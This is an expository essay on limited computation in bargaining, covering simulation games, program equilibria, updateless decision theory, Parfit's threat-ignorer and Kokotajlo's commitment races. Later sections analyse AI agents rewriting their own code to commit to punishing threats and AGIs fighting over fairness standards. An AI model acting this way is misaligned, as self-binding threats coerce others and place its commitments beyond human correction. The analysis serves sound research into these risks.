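| On her own plan, raising its value to 3 | 2 | (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 |
| On Bob's problem, learning what his plan is worth | 2 or 6, as needed | (8 + 4)/2 = 6 |

She would get only 4 if she always offered 6. Her best use of the hour is to find out how little Bob will accept.

Bargainers can also waste computing time. Suppose instead that Bob has the last hour, his own plan is worth 2, and everyone will know the results of his work. If he spends the hour on the joint plan, its value will rise from 10 to 14, but Ann will still offer him 2. If he spends it on his own plan, that plan's value will rise to 5 and she will have to offer him 5. So he works on his own plan, even though neither of them will use it. Each gets 5 from the joint plan, which could have been worth 14.

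Larson and Sandholm also consider cases in which the agents don't know who will make the offer. If a coin toss will decide, Bob expects (5 + 9)/2 = 7 from working on his own plan and (2 + 13)/2 = 7.5 from working on the joint one, so he works on the joint plan. Ann then expects (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5, more than the 5 she got when she was sure to make the offer, so she gains by giving up some of her power, as in Schelling's cases.

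But having less computing power isn't an advantage in this example. If Bob's computer couldn't handle his own problem, he would have to accept 2. The limits in this model make computing time scarce, so the agents have to choose how to use it. A tighter limit doesn't by itself help the agent who has it, because a bargainer with less time usually has a worse plan to fall back on.

### When one player can simulate the other

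*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies players who can run a copy of an opponent, which may be possible if the opponent is a computer program. It takes an ordinary game between two players, Ann and Bob, and gives Ann an extra action called "simulate". If Ann simulates, she learns exactly what Bob will do, plays her best response, and loses an amount c from her payoff. Bob can't simulate her, and he can't see whether she has simulated him.

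They define the value of simulating as the difference between what Ann would get by responding to each of Bob's actions separately and what she would get from the best single strategy against his usual mixture:

Σ P(b) [max over a of u(a, b)] − max over a of Σ P(b) u(a, b).

This is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's proof. In any equilibrium where Ann simulates sometimes but not always, it equals c, because otherwise she would prefer to simulate always or never.

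Kovařík and colleagues motivate their work with a saver who is deciding whether to give $100,000 to a company's AI system to manage. If the AI cooperates, the saver and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could have instructed it to steal everything. Without simulation, the saver does not invest. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company makes it steal 7% of the time. On average, the saver gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation makes such improvements possible in a broad class of games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player.

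In other games, simulation hurts the simulator. In their "commitment game", Ann's payoff comes first and she is the one who can simulate:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays left, because it gives him 1 more whatever Ann does. Ann's best response is down, which gives her 2. If she is certain to simulate him, he expects her to best-respond to whatever he plays. Left would lead to down and give him 1, while right would lead to up and give him 2. So he plays right, and she gets 1.

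Ann can choose whether to simulate Bob, and simulating hurts her even if it is free. With free simulation, the equilibrium in which she gets 2 still exists, but it is fragile. If there is even a slight chance that Bob will play Right by mistake, she does better to simulate, and if he expects her to simulate, he will play Right on purpose. The equilibrium disappears if someone pays her to simulate.

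Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob can start a business that will earn each of them 100. Bob then protects the profits with a four-letter password. If Ann guesses it, she takes the money and gets 200, and Bob gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to prison and gets −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If she can easily simulate Bob choosing his password, he won't go into business with her.

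| Game | Effect on the simulator | Effect on the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting an AI with savings | Gains | Gains |
| Guessing a number, winner takes from loser | Gains | Loses |
| Commitment game | Loses | Gains |
| Business with a password | Loses | Loses |

Computing less than she could gives a player an advantage only in the last two of these games. In the commitment game, Bob gains because Ann simulates him, and Ann would prefer to be unable to simulate him.

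Kovařík and colleagues also discuss Chicken, and say that the effect depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. With the payoffs used in the earlier sections, suppose simulating Bob costs Ann 0.09. There are then three equilibria:

- Ann goes straight without simulating, and Bob swerves. She gets 1 and he gets −1.
- Ann swerves without simulating, and Bob goes straight. She gets −1 and he gets 1.
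- Ann simulates nine times out of eleven and otherwise goes straight, and Bob goes straight one time in a hundred. She gets 0.89 on average and he gets −1.

The old mixed equilibrium, in which each player got −0.1, no longer exists, because simulating Bob would be worth 0.9 to Ann there, far more than it now costs. Being able to simulate Bob needn't hurt Ann, and in the third equilibrium it helps her. But if someone pays her 0.01 each time she simulates, she always does it, Bob always goes straight, and she gets −0.99.

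This refines the earlier result about the hidden camera, which hurt Ann because Bob was certain that she would see his move. If looking takes her even a little effort, she has a reason not to look when she expects him to swerve, and there can be an equilibrium in which she goes straight without looking. A small effort of thinking that the other player can see can therefore help make a refusal to think credible, although it doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

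The model assumes that a simulator always plays her best response to what she learns. If Ann could simulate Bob and still go straight, he would have less reason to exploit her.

### Simulating an opponent who randomises

In the models so far, simulating Bob reveals his exact move, even if he chose it at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), simulation reveals only the probabilities. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Ann can pay to learn the probability that it will cooperate, but not what it will do this time.

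This undoes the benefit of simulation in a simple trust game. Let Ann and Bob each gain $20,000 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, he takes $100,000 from her. Simulating the robot costs $2,000. If it cooperates with probability q, trusting it gives her, in thousands of dollars,

20q − 100(1 − q),

which is at least 0 if q is at least 5/6. Once she has simulated the robot, the $2,000 is gone whatever she does, so she trusts any robot that reaches this threshold. Bob therefore has no reason to send one that cooperates more than five times out of six. But against such a robot she only breaks even before the cost of simulating it, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she walks away. Bob loses too, because he can't stop himself from exploiting her willingness to check.

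Ann does better if she can also trust the robot partially. Partial trust gives each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and transfers $25,000 from her to Bob if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if q is at least 75/85, or about 88%. Bob wants her full trust, so in equilibrium he sends a robot that reliable 92% of the time and one that always defects the rest of the time. Ann sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without checking. These figures give her an average of about $3,400 and him about $17,200.

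Learning less about an opponent can also help the simulator directly. If Ann simulates Bob and learns only that he picks his password at random, she can't steal the money, so he can safely go into business with her. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a simulator who learns only probabilities can produce better results for both players when cooperation requires some privacy. They also prove that there is no efficient general method for telling whether this sort of simulation will help in a given game, unless a large class of notoriously difficult problems can also be solved efficiently.

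*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a broader survey of related questions, cites recent work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer on equilibria in which AI agents base their play on predictions of each other, rather than only one side being able to predict.

### Paying to simulate, and being simulated

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, each player submits a program that can read both programs and simulate the other player's. If a player's program runs for t steps, her payoff is multiplied by δ^t, where δ is slightly less than 1. If her program never stops, she gets nothing.

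One of Fortnow's examples is a game in which each player names a whole number. The larger number wins 100, and equal numbers win 50 each. Ordinarily this game has no equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's version, both players can submit programs that name 1 if they recognise each other. If Ann's program doesn't recognise Bob's, it simulates Bob's program and names a number one larger. Bob therefore gets nothing by submitting a program that computes an enormous number, and he also gets nothing if his program runs forever. Both players do best with short programs, and each gets almost 50.

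Bob has a reason to keep his program simple here because Ann's program punishes him for using any program other than the agreed one. The penalty on running time also makes an endless computation worthless instead of leaving both players stuck.

Fortnow's other example is chess, where the only reason to limit computation is that each step reduces the eventual payoff. Suppose a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1, and the discount factor per step, δ, is 1 − 10^−12. A player who takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps to find a guaranteed win gets less than if she had resigned at once. Perfect play would take far longer than that with any known method, so she should look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. As in the primality example, a faster computer would help her.

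### A player who chooses her own limit

None of these models has Ann and Bob each decide how much to think and show the other that decision. Gilboa and Samet limit only one player, and Larson and Sandholm's agents don't choose how much computing power they have. Halpern and Pass come closer, because their players can in effect limit themselves by choosing simple machines. But the players choose without seeing each other's machines, so Ann can't use a simple machine to influence Bob's choice. Halpern and Pass also don't count the computation a player needs to work out which machine is best, whereas Ann might have to do the very thinking she wants to avoid in order to decide how much to do.

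In the models with simulation, neither player sets the cost c. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues mention that Bob might influence it in practice, by making his robot harder to understand when he wants to avoid prediction or easier when he wants Ann's trust. Even then, Ann couldn't choose to raise c for her own simulations. Fortnow's players can read each other's programs, so Bob's program can respond if Ann's ignores him. But they submit their programs simultaneously, so neither can announce a limit and have the other choose a program in response.

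A model of the tactic would need an earlier stage in which Ann and Bob each choose a computation cap that the other can see. It would also have to specify what each can work out before choosing a cap, and whether either can wait to see the other's. If Ann gains by committing to a low cap before Bob does, Bob has the same reason to hurry, and both might cap their reasoning before either notices that the other has.

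## Reasoning fully but not acting on the result

The hidden camera hurt Ann only because Bob knew she would adapt to what it showed her. If she could watch him go straight and still not swerve, she would have no reason to smash the camera. So Ann's main alternative to staying ignorant is to work out as much as she likes about Bob, and then do what she would have decided to do before she knew any of it. The updateless agents mentioned earlier decide this way.

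### Choosing a policy before looking

A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything a player might learn. If Ann will see Bob's move before she makes her own, she has four policies to choose from. Suppose Bob can predict which one she will follow:

| Ann's policy | Bob gets by swerving | Bob gets by going straight | Bob's choice | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | −1 | −10 | Swerve | +1 |
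| Always swerve | 0 | +1 | Go straight | −1 |
| Do the opposite of what Bob does | −1 | +1 | Go straight | −1 |
| Do the same as Bob | 0 | −10 | Swerve | 0 |

An updateless Ann works through this table before she looks at the road. She considers what Bob would do if he foresaw each policy, then picks the one that leaves her best off, which is going straight whatever Bob does. When she later sees his car, she follows that policy without recalculating. An ordinary player would swerve on seeing Bob go straight, which amounts to following the third policy.

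Suppose, though, that one driver in twenty can't predict her and goes straight whatever she does. Always going straight then gives her 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, while doing the opposite of what the other driver does gives her −1, so the updateless policy is still much better on average. But when a car keeps coming at her, she knows that its driver can't predict her and that she will lose 10 by going straight instead of 1 by swerving. She goes straight anyway because she still gives weight to the nineteen in twenty drivers who would have swerved.

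In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski distinguishes cases where ignoring what you know benefits you from cases where it benefits only other versions of you. The standard example of the second type is counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ($1,000 − $100)/2 = $450. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $100, and the gain belongs to a version of you who saw tails and doesn't exist.

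Ann's policy is closer to the first type against a perfect predictor, because refusing to swerve ensures that she never meets Bob going straight. If one driver in twenty is obstinate, her policy is of the second type. Demski thinks agents can handle the first type more objectively, whereas the benefit in the second depends entirely on the agent's initial probabilities.

Ignoring information has an obvious advantage over not having it, which is that Ann can still use it elsewhere. Suppose half the cars she meets are the driverless ones from before, which veer off nine times in ten, and the other half have a Bob at the wheel who can tell how she makes decisions:

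| How Ann decides | Against a driverless car | Against Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every car and adapts to it | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Predicts no car and goes straight | −0.1 | +1 | 0.45 |
| Predicts every car, but adapts only to driverless ones | 0.8 | +1 | 0.9 |

The rule against predicting anyone, which looked fairly good earlier, earns only half as much as the updateless policy in the last row. Ann has to treat a program that Bob installed to exploit her as Bob, even if it is as unresponsive as a driverless car. If she could adopt the updateless policy, she would have no reason to limit her reasoning.

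### The thinking that comes before the policy

Ann had to deliberate to fill in the table of policies. She had to know the payoffs, understand that Bob would predict her, and work out his best response to each policy. This takes a few seconds in Chicken, but it might take weeks in a harder conflict, and during that time she may learn the fact she was supposed to choose without knowing.

Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why this difficulty doesn't arise in the simple models where updateless choice is well defined. The agent in those models already knows every logical fact and learns only from observation, so it can choose a complete policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it blindly.

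A real agent's later selves know more logic than it does. It can't write down what to do for every result they might compute, because it doesn't yet understand what those results could be. So it has to choose a complicated program instead of a simple list, and hand control to something more capable than itself. Garrabrant compares this to how a person might try to direct a powerful AI. If Ann's early self leaves the instruction "do whatever turns out to be best", her later self may learn that Bob is going straight and decide that swerving is best.

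#### Thinking briefly, then at length

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), also by Demski, describes a way for a limited agent to approximate updateless choice. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that works like a betting market on mathematical statements and improves its probabilities the longer it runs. If the agent can run the market for n steps in all, it goes through three stages:

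1. It runs the market for a much smaller number of steps, f(n).
2. Using the rough probabilities it has by then, it chooses a policy, which is a program that takes the market's later state and gives an action.
3. It runs the market for the full n steps and does what the policy prescribes.

Choosing a policy early and keeping to it gives the right answer in Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent lost $999,000 because it could compute what its predictor had done. Suppose the predictor can think for an hour and the agent for a day. If the agent chooses its policy after a minute, the predictor has time to work out that policy. The agent can foresee this, so it chooses to take only the opaque box, and the predictor puts $1 million in it. Later in the day the agent will calculate what is in the box, but by then its policy is fixed. If it had thought for two hours before choosing, it would already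 have known what was in the box and would have taken both boxes.

So the result depends on f. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose f. The agent has to stop after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything it should ignore. Stopping earlier protects the agent in more cases, but makes it take less plausible possibilities seriously.

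In Chicken, Ann has to think long enough to understand that Bob is predicting her, but stop before she learns what he has decided. If his program takes an hour to trace, she has plenty of time to do both. But a program that always goes straight takes almost no time to trace, so Bob has some influence over how early she needs to stop.

Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that choosing early is always better if one of the options is to choose later ("UDT" is updateless decision theory). Ann might therefore decide early to put off the decision, but she would have to judge correctly, after very little thought, whether she was ready to choose. Her early beliefs would at least have to reflect how bad they were. Logical induction, which Demski considers the best available theory of logical uncertainty, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs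 after a short run.

Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could add another stage, an even shorter run that decides how to use the short one. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logical facts, replied that each extra stage further protects the agent from learning too much, but leaves the first choice to an agent that knows even less.

#### Knowing that an answer is far away

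Ann may also be unable to tell how close she is to an answer. Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging in which the "coin" is whether some large number is prime. He asks how many shortcuts for recognising primes the agent should use before it decides whether to pay. If the number ends in 4, it isn't prime, and most people would see that before they had decided anything.

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a version using proof searches. The agent examines only short proofs. The predictor examines longer proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, and determining the coin's outcome takes even longer proofs. If the agent pays, it loses $100 on one side of the coin and gets $10,000 on the other. It can quickly prove that paying yields a total of $9,900 across the two cases, finds nothing better, and pays.

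The commenter thought this success was partly luck. We know that the coin is hard to settle, but the agent can't prove that the predictor is unable to settle it. If the predictor could, it would also reward agents that refuse to pay. The agent never properly compares paying with refusing, because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. According to the commenter, an agent too weak to prove how the coin landed is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to settle. Demski replied that the agent might guess this from experience, much as cryptographers assume without proof that certain problems are hard. That seems a reasonable way for Ann to judge a complicated program of Bob's. But her guess could be wrong, and if she happens to find the answer before choosing a policy, she can't unlearn it.

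#### An agent that proves too much

Two commenters on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argued about whether thinking more could harm an updateless agent in Chicken. One thought it couldn't, because the agent would swerve for a driver who had always been mad but could deliberately crash into a clever driver who had made himself mad to exploit it. Clever drivers would foresee this and stay sane. The commenter then defined the agent as one that looks for proofs of the minimum payoff each action would get it and takes the action with the highest proven minimum.

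The second commenter imagined playing Chicken against this agent as a human with far less computing power. The human would go straight, reasoning that the agent would simulate her, prove that she was going straight, and conclude that swerving was its best option. The first commenter agreed that the agent would swerve and the human wouldn't.

The agent was meant to deter such opponents, but its definition let it treat the human opponent's move as settled once it had proved what that move was. To deter them, it would have to choose as if the opponent's move depended on its own, even after finding that proof. The second commenter added that extra thinking can hurt an agent even if nobody exploits it, because the agent may become too hard to predict and lose chances to cooperate.

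### Soto's trade-off

In 2024 Soto argued that Ann can't avoid this choice by finding a cleverer method. For each fact, she can either let it affect what she does and risk manipulation, as with the hidden camera, or act without regard to it and risk a mistake.

An obvious answer is to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. Soto thinks this only moves the problem up a level. Ann needs some procedure for deciding which facts to use:

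- If the procedure takes all the facts into account, Bob's move can still influence her through it.
- If it doesn't, she settled in advance what to ignore, and may have settled it badly.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent shouldn't be afraid of information or need to stay ignorant, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had called updateless agents "scared" only as a caricature. Ann is free to learn that Bob is going straight, but she has to decide beforehand, based on her beliefs at the time, whether this will affect her action. No rule gives the right answer for every set of beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash. Soto and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether very intelligent agents would converge on compatible ideas of fairness.

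The trade-off would be mild if Ann knew what she would need a fact for. In Soto's example, you might someday face a counterfactual mugging based on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, so you would rather not let that digit affect your choices. If your only other possible use for the digit were to answer a quiz-show host, you could plan to compute it if the host asks, answer, and then forget it. But people usually don't know what situations they will face or which facts will matter in them. *Open-minded updatelessness* would let an agent revise its starting beliefs when it thinks of possibilities it had never considered, although this can't in general preserve full protection against exploitation.

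One of Soto's readers suggested that an agent should act on everything it computes but ignore what it observes. This rule would at least never discourage clear thinking. The reader accepted that such an agent would do somewhat worse in games where ignoring a computation is advantageous. In Chicken, the agent would go straight if it saw Bob going straight, but would swerve if it worked out from his program that he would go straight. Bob could therefore make it swerve by giving it a copy of his program. Soto also doubted that there is a sharp line between computing and observing.

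Soto seems right that Ann can't both respond to a given fact and be immune to manipulation through it. But his argument doesn't show how many facts present this problem. He mentions unpublished results in which updateless agents do well in the long run, assuming not too much of the available information is harmful to learn. He also thinks agents could conceivably find whole subjects that are usually safe to think about. If Ann can recognise such subjects early, she can learn a great deal before she has to choose a policy.

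### Parfit's threat-ignorer

A separate objection is that even if Ann has chosen a good policy, it may not be rational for her to follow it when the time comes.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example called "My Slavery" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to set off the bomb. Suppose the slave can make himself into someone who visibly ignores all threats and believes that ignoring them is always rational. The threatener would then gain nothing by threatening him. There is a small risk that the threatener might still threaten him, but the slave would almost certainly gain his freedom, so it is rational for him to make the change.

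In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", the threatener briefly forgets that the other man has changed. He demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The former slave knows the threat is real, but he ignores it, and they both die.

Parfit holds that it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer, but that it is not rational for him to ignore this threat. He knows that refusing will be disastrous for him and benefit nobody. His belief that he should refuse was useful to acquire, but that doesn't make it true. Parfit would presumably also say that an updateless Ann makes a mistake if she goes straight when she sees the one obstinate driver in twenty coming, even though her policy was worth having.

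Parfit was arguing against the philosopher David Gauthier, who defended the opposite view in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. For Gauthier, a disposition is rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and a choice is rational if it expresses such a disposition. On this view, the man on the island is unlucky but acts rationally when he refuses to hand over the coconut, because someone who always did what was best at the moment of choice would have remained a slave.

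Gauthier later narrowed this view. In a 1994 article he argued that it is rational to go on with a plan only while one can expect to do at least as well as if one had never adopted it. This test still supports keeping many promises. The stranded hitchhiker who pays his driver on reaching town is better off than if he had never planned to pay, since the driver would have left him in the desert. But the test doesn't support carrying out a threat that has failed. If Ann goes straight against a driver who won't swerve, she loses 10, whereas if she had never adopted her policy she would have swerved and lost 1. By this test she should swerve, and if Bob knows that she accepts it, he has no reason to yield.

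Parfit seems right that crashing does Ann no good once the other driver can't be deterred. But Bob's choice depends on whether she would crash, not on whether crashing would be rational, so the argument matters to him mainly if it would persuade her. If Ann agrees with Parfit, she has a good reason to give up her policy just when Bob wants her to. This may be why Parfit's slave has to change his beliefs as well as his disposition.

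### What ignorance adds

Ann can avoid this conflict with her own judgment if she doesn't know what the other driver will do. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other driver will go straight, then going straight is her best choice, and although she may still crash, she won't have knowingly chosen to.

Once the other driver has chosen, though, she would still gain by looking, because it can no longer affect what he does. Looking would raise her expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, so she has to resist a temptation worth 0.45. If she had looked and seen a car coming straight at her, she would have to resist the temptation to swerve, which would be worth 9, the difference between losing 10 and losing 1. On average the two temptations are worth the same, since she would see such a car only 5% of the time. But someone who can easily pass up 0.45 may not be able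 to pass up 9, especially if the 9 stands for her life.

Ignorance therefore helps an agent who can't trust herself to ignore what she knows. Humans often have this problem. Whether a machine would have it depends on how it makes decisions and whether it can rewrite its own rules. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which several kinds of updateless agents would preserve their properties over time. An agent that met such conditions would have less need to hide facts from its later self.

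Ann needn't be perfectly reliable, either. Suppose Bob thinks that if she sees him going straight, she will hold firm with probability w and otherwise swerve. By going straight he gets

(1 − w) − 10w = 1 − 11w,

and by swerving he gets −1. So he swerves if w is above 2/11, or about 18%. If a crash cost him only 3, w would have to be above 1/2. Self-control therefore matters more against an opponent who has less to lose.

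Even with perfect self-control, Ann may have a reason to stay ignorant if Bob can check what she has computed but not what she will do with it. Suppose he can read a log of every program her car's computer has run, so he can tell whether she has traced his program but not whether she would ignore the result. If he thinks only 10% of drivers would ignore it, he will go straight against anyone who has traced his program. Even if Ann is one of the 10%, she can't prove it, so after tracing the program she does best to swerve and get −1, because going straight would get her −10. If the log showed that she hadn't traced it, and Bob therefore expected her to go straight, he would swerve and she would get +1.

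Yudkowsky claimed that agents never need to stay ignorant, except when some "perverse" agent punishes them, at a cost to itself, for having learned something. *Doubts about Updatelessness* similarly discusses a predictor that rewards or penalises an agent for how it thinks instead of what it does. But Bob isn't perverse, since he treats drivers who trace his program worse only because most of them would swerve. If he could read Ann's whole decision procedure instead of just the log, he would see that she was going to hold firm, and tracing his program would do her no harm.

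The same difficulty explains why Schelling's government has to keep its income figures from the tax office. If the office saw them, taxpayers couldn't easily check whether it was keeping a promise to ignore them.

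## What happens when both sides limit their reasoning

Ann gains from capping her computation only if Bob is still thinking. He has to notice that she has stopped, work out that she will go straight, and swerve. But he has the same reason to stop thinking as she does, and if they both stop, neither will swerve.

Throwing out steering wheels carries a similar danger, but Ann can check whether Bob still has his wheel before she throws out hers. She can't check whether Bob has capped his reasoning before she caps her own, because finding out that he has would tell her he is going straight, which is what she wanted to avoid learning.

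### Choosing whether to think

Suppose Ann and Bob each decide, without knowing what the other decides, whether to think or to cap their reasoning and go straight. A driver who thinks will see that the other has capped and will swerve. If both think, they play ordinary Chicken and each expects −0.1, as in the mixed equilibrium. The payoffs are then:

| | Bob thinks | Bob caps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann thinks** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
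| **Ann caps** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is Chicken again, with −0.1 in place of 0 in one cell. It has two pure equilibria, in which one driver caps and the other thinks, and each driver would like to be the one who caps. There is also a symmetric equilibrium. (What follows is an original calculation from the Chicken payoffs, not a published result.) If Bob caps with probability x, Ann's expected payoffs are

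capping: (1 − x) − 10x = 1 − 11x

thinking: −0.1(1 − x) − x = −0.1 − 0.9x.

These are equal when x = 1.1/10.1, about 0.109. Each driver then expects about −0.198, so having the option to cap roughly doubles the expected loss. The chance of a crash also doubles, from 1% to 2%, with about 1.2% coming from meetings where both drivers cap and about 0.8% from meetings where both think and go straight.

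The loss grows if they have several chances to cap. Suppose that after each chance they see whether anyone has capped, and if nobody has, they get another. Let L be what each expects to lose if neither caps this time. By the same method, each caps with probability (1 + L)/(10 + L) and expects to lose (1 + 10L)/(10 + L):

| Chances to cap | Each driver's expected loss | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
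| None | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8.0% |
| No limit | Approaches 1 | Approaches 10% |

A driver who always swerves never loses more than 1. With enough chances to cap their reasoning, the drivers do no better on average than if each had swerved against an opponent who always goes straight.

They can avoid the extra loss if they have a way to know which of them should cap their reasoning, such as a custom that the heavier car goes first. Ann would have to know the custom and which car is heavier, so her cap would have to let her consider both.

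### Commitment races

In these examples, Ann and Bob get their chances to commit at fixed times. If they can choose when to commit, each may try to commit first, which Kokotajlo calls a commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* is about "consequentialists", his term for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how the situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to a credible threat even if the other side created the danger on purpose.

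Concern for reputation usually limits this. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over his lunch money if he expects that to bring more bullying later. But sometimes the stakes are too high for reputation to matter, or nobody else is watching. Whoever commits first can then largely control what the other does. "First" here refers to logical order, so an agent can commit too late simply because it has learned too much.

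Kokotajlo argues that this makes agents commit too early. An agent has a good reason to wait, since it will understand the situation better later, but it also wants to influence others who may already be learning about it. It therefore commits sooner, and with less knowledge, than it would if nobody else were involved. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot.

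For example, suppose Ann can commit on odd days and Bob on even days, for ten days. The longer they think, the better the arrangement they can make, so a commitment on day n leads to a deal worth a total of 4n. The player who commits gets 3n and the other gets n. If they wait until day 10, Bob gets 30 and Ann gets 10. But Ann would do better to commit on day 9 and get 27. Foreseeing this, Bob would do better to commit on day 8 and get 24 instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so Ann commits on day 1 and gets 3 while Bob gets 1. With these shares, a player gains by waiting for the other to commit the next day only if the extra day of thought would more than triple the value of the deal.

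One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they may not yet be that clever when they commit. Another is that an agent that falls for this argument would also fall for other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so couldn't hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

People don't often get into fights like this, perhaps because they can't easily bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't have done it for long. Kokotajlo thinks artificial agents could bind themselves more easily, by altering their own code, but he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

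The argument that an agent can have a reason to commit before it is ready seems right, but it is less clear how early the agent would commit. In the ten-day example, each player is sure that the other will commit at the next opportunity. If Ann thought Bob would probably wait several days, she might wait too. The essay has no model of what agents would believe about each other.

### Two ideas of a fair share

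In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two artificial general intelligences each think a little about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

These are two rules for choosing one agreement out of all those that are possible. Both start from what the players would get if they didn't agree. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over that outcome:

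(Ann's gain) × (Bob's gain).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, starts from the most each player could gain from any agreement that left the other no worse off than if they failed to agree. It then gives both players the largest possible gains in the same ratio as these maximums.

Suppose Ann and Bob can share a machine for 10 hours, and neither can use it unless they agree. Each hour of use is worth 1 to either of them, but Bob only has 5 hours of work. The product of their gains is largest when each has 5 hours, since 5 × 5 = 25. For the other solution, the most Ann could gain is 10 and the most Bob could gain is 5, so she should get twice as much as he does:

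| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

If Bob could use all 10 hours, both solutions would give Ann and Bob 5 each. A supporter of the Nash solution can say that Bob's 5-hour limit makes no difference, since an even split is still possible. Ann can reply that an even split makes her give up half of what she could have had, while Bob gives up nothing.

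If Ann commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, they claim 11 hours 40 minutes between them, and each considers the other a bully. If they swap commitments, they claim only 8 hours 20 minutes and have no reason to fight. Different opinions about fairness therefore lead to war only when each side holds the opinion that favours it. Kokotajlo's agents commit long before they meet, so they can't know which solution will favour them.

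Real bargainers also have trouble when there is more than one plausible standard. Vincent Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013) describe experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators in which pairs of people divided 100 lottery tickets. Each player's share was his chance of winning his own prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. When each knew only his own prize, almost all pairs agreed on 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, they had a second standard, equal average winnings, which meant giving 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize. The agreements then varied much more and averaged about halfway between the two standards.

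In the three experiments Crawford describes, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree. Failure was most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when it wasn't public knowledge who knew what. Players could have agreed on the 50–50 division whether or not they knew the prizes, but knowing the prizes gave them something to disagree about.

More study of game theory might not settle which solution is right, either. In a well-known model by Ariel Rubinstein, bargainers take turns making offers and lose something by waiting. As Crawford explains, when they are equally patient and the delays become very short, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. But Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, gets a different result from a model in which players repeatedly make demands and face a penalty for backing down. When the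 penalties become extremely large, and the players never stay with a plan they would both prefer to renegotiate, they immediately agree on a solution that Kalai proposed in 1977. It gives the players gains in a fixed proportion, which here depends on their patience and their penalties for backing down. Two agents could therefore make incompatible demands even if each bases its demand on a respectable model.

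### When commitments collide

Long before anyone wrote about commitment races, economists had studied what happens when both bargainers try to commit themselves. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first formal analysis. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) describes Crawford's model and presents a simpler version.

In Crawford's model, two bargainers make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns whether backing down would bring no penalty or a penalty so large that they are stuck with their demand. Both then decide whether to back down, and if neither does, there is no deal. Crawford found that when the chance of being stuck is small, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

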